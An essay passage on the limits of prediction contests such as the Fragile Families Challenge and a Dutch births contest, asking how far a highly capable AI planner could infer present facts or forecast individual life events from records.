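Agreement among the teams suggests that the data contained little more to find, but it is not proof. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out two conditions that a contest must meet before anyone can conclude that an outcome is inherently unpredictable. First, the methods must be varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model in the contest to come close to the best possible model. Second, the poor results must not be due to missing or badly measured information. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that the Fragile Families Challenge met neither condition, since it had three times as many variables as families, and important facts that came up in the interviews were missing from the data.

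An invented case shows how every team could miss the same thing. Suppose a child did well exactly when an odd number of three yes-or-no variables were "yes". If yes and no were equally likely for each variable, and the variables were independent, no single variable or pair would help predict the result. Cantrell and colleagues' models began by picking the variables with the strongest individual links to the outcome, so they would probably have discarded all three. Yet there are only about 361 billion ways to choose three variables out of 12,942, so identifying the right set takes 38 bits, and the results of 50 children would almost certainly be enough.

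Real lives probably contain few rules like this one, but less extreme combinations are plausible, and a system with extensive knowledge of families might look for them. Freiesleben and Zezulka also mention a contest, begun in 1994, to predict the shapes of proteins. Many years later, a new machine-learning method, whose developers won a Nobel Prize, did far better than everything before it, so the earlier scores were not the limit of what could be predicted.

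The Dutch results make a similar breakthrough less likely for births, because teams with four million examples and very different methods got similar scores. But those results date from 2024 and the American contest from 2017, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Cantrell and colleagues also leave open how newer methods such as TabPFN would do on their 484 outcomes. A superintelligence may well improve on the scores in all of these tests, but it would be surprising if it predicted from Bella's answers at age 9 that her father was about to die.

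### Forecasts and present facts

Bella's case also shows why these contests overstate how hard it is to infer present conditions. The teams had to predict events years after their data ended, so their errors included the effects of all the chance events in between. Yan and Rahal note that uncertainty grows with the time to the event, and that it is easier to predict someone's vote at the next election than two elections after that. No register could show in 2020 who would have a child by the end of 2023, but the register of births contained the answer by 2024. Similarly, whether a bridge is standing today is already settled, and the answer may have left traces that a planner can read.

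The advantage disappears if the planner's records are old. A planner with a census from six years ago is in much the same position as the American teams, who had to predict outcomes at age 15 from files that ended at age 9. Deaths and quarrels since the census are already settled facts, but a planner that has seen no trace of them can do no better than if they were still in the future.

Many plans also depend on forecasts. Even if the planner correctly identified the schoolteacher as the person to approach, it would still have to predict how that person would respond to an unexpected request. The schoolteacher might also fall ill before the food arrived.
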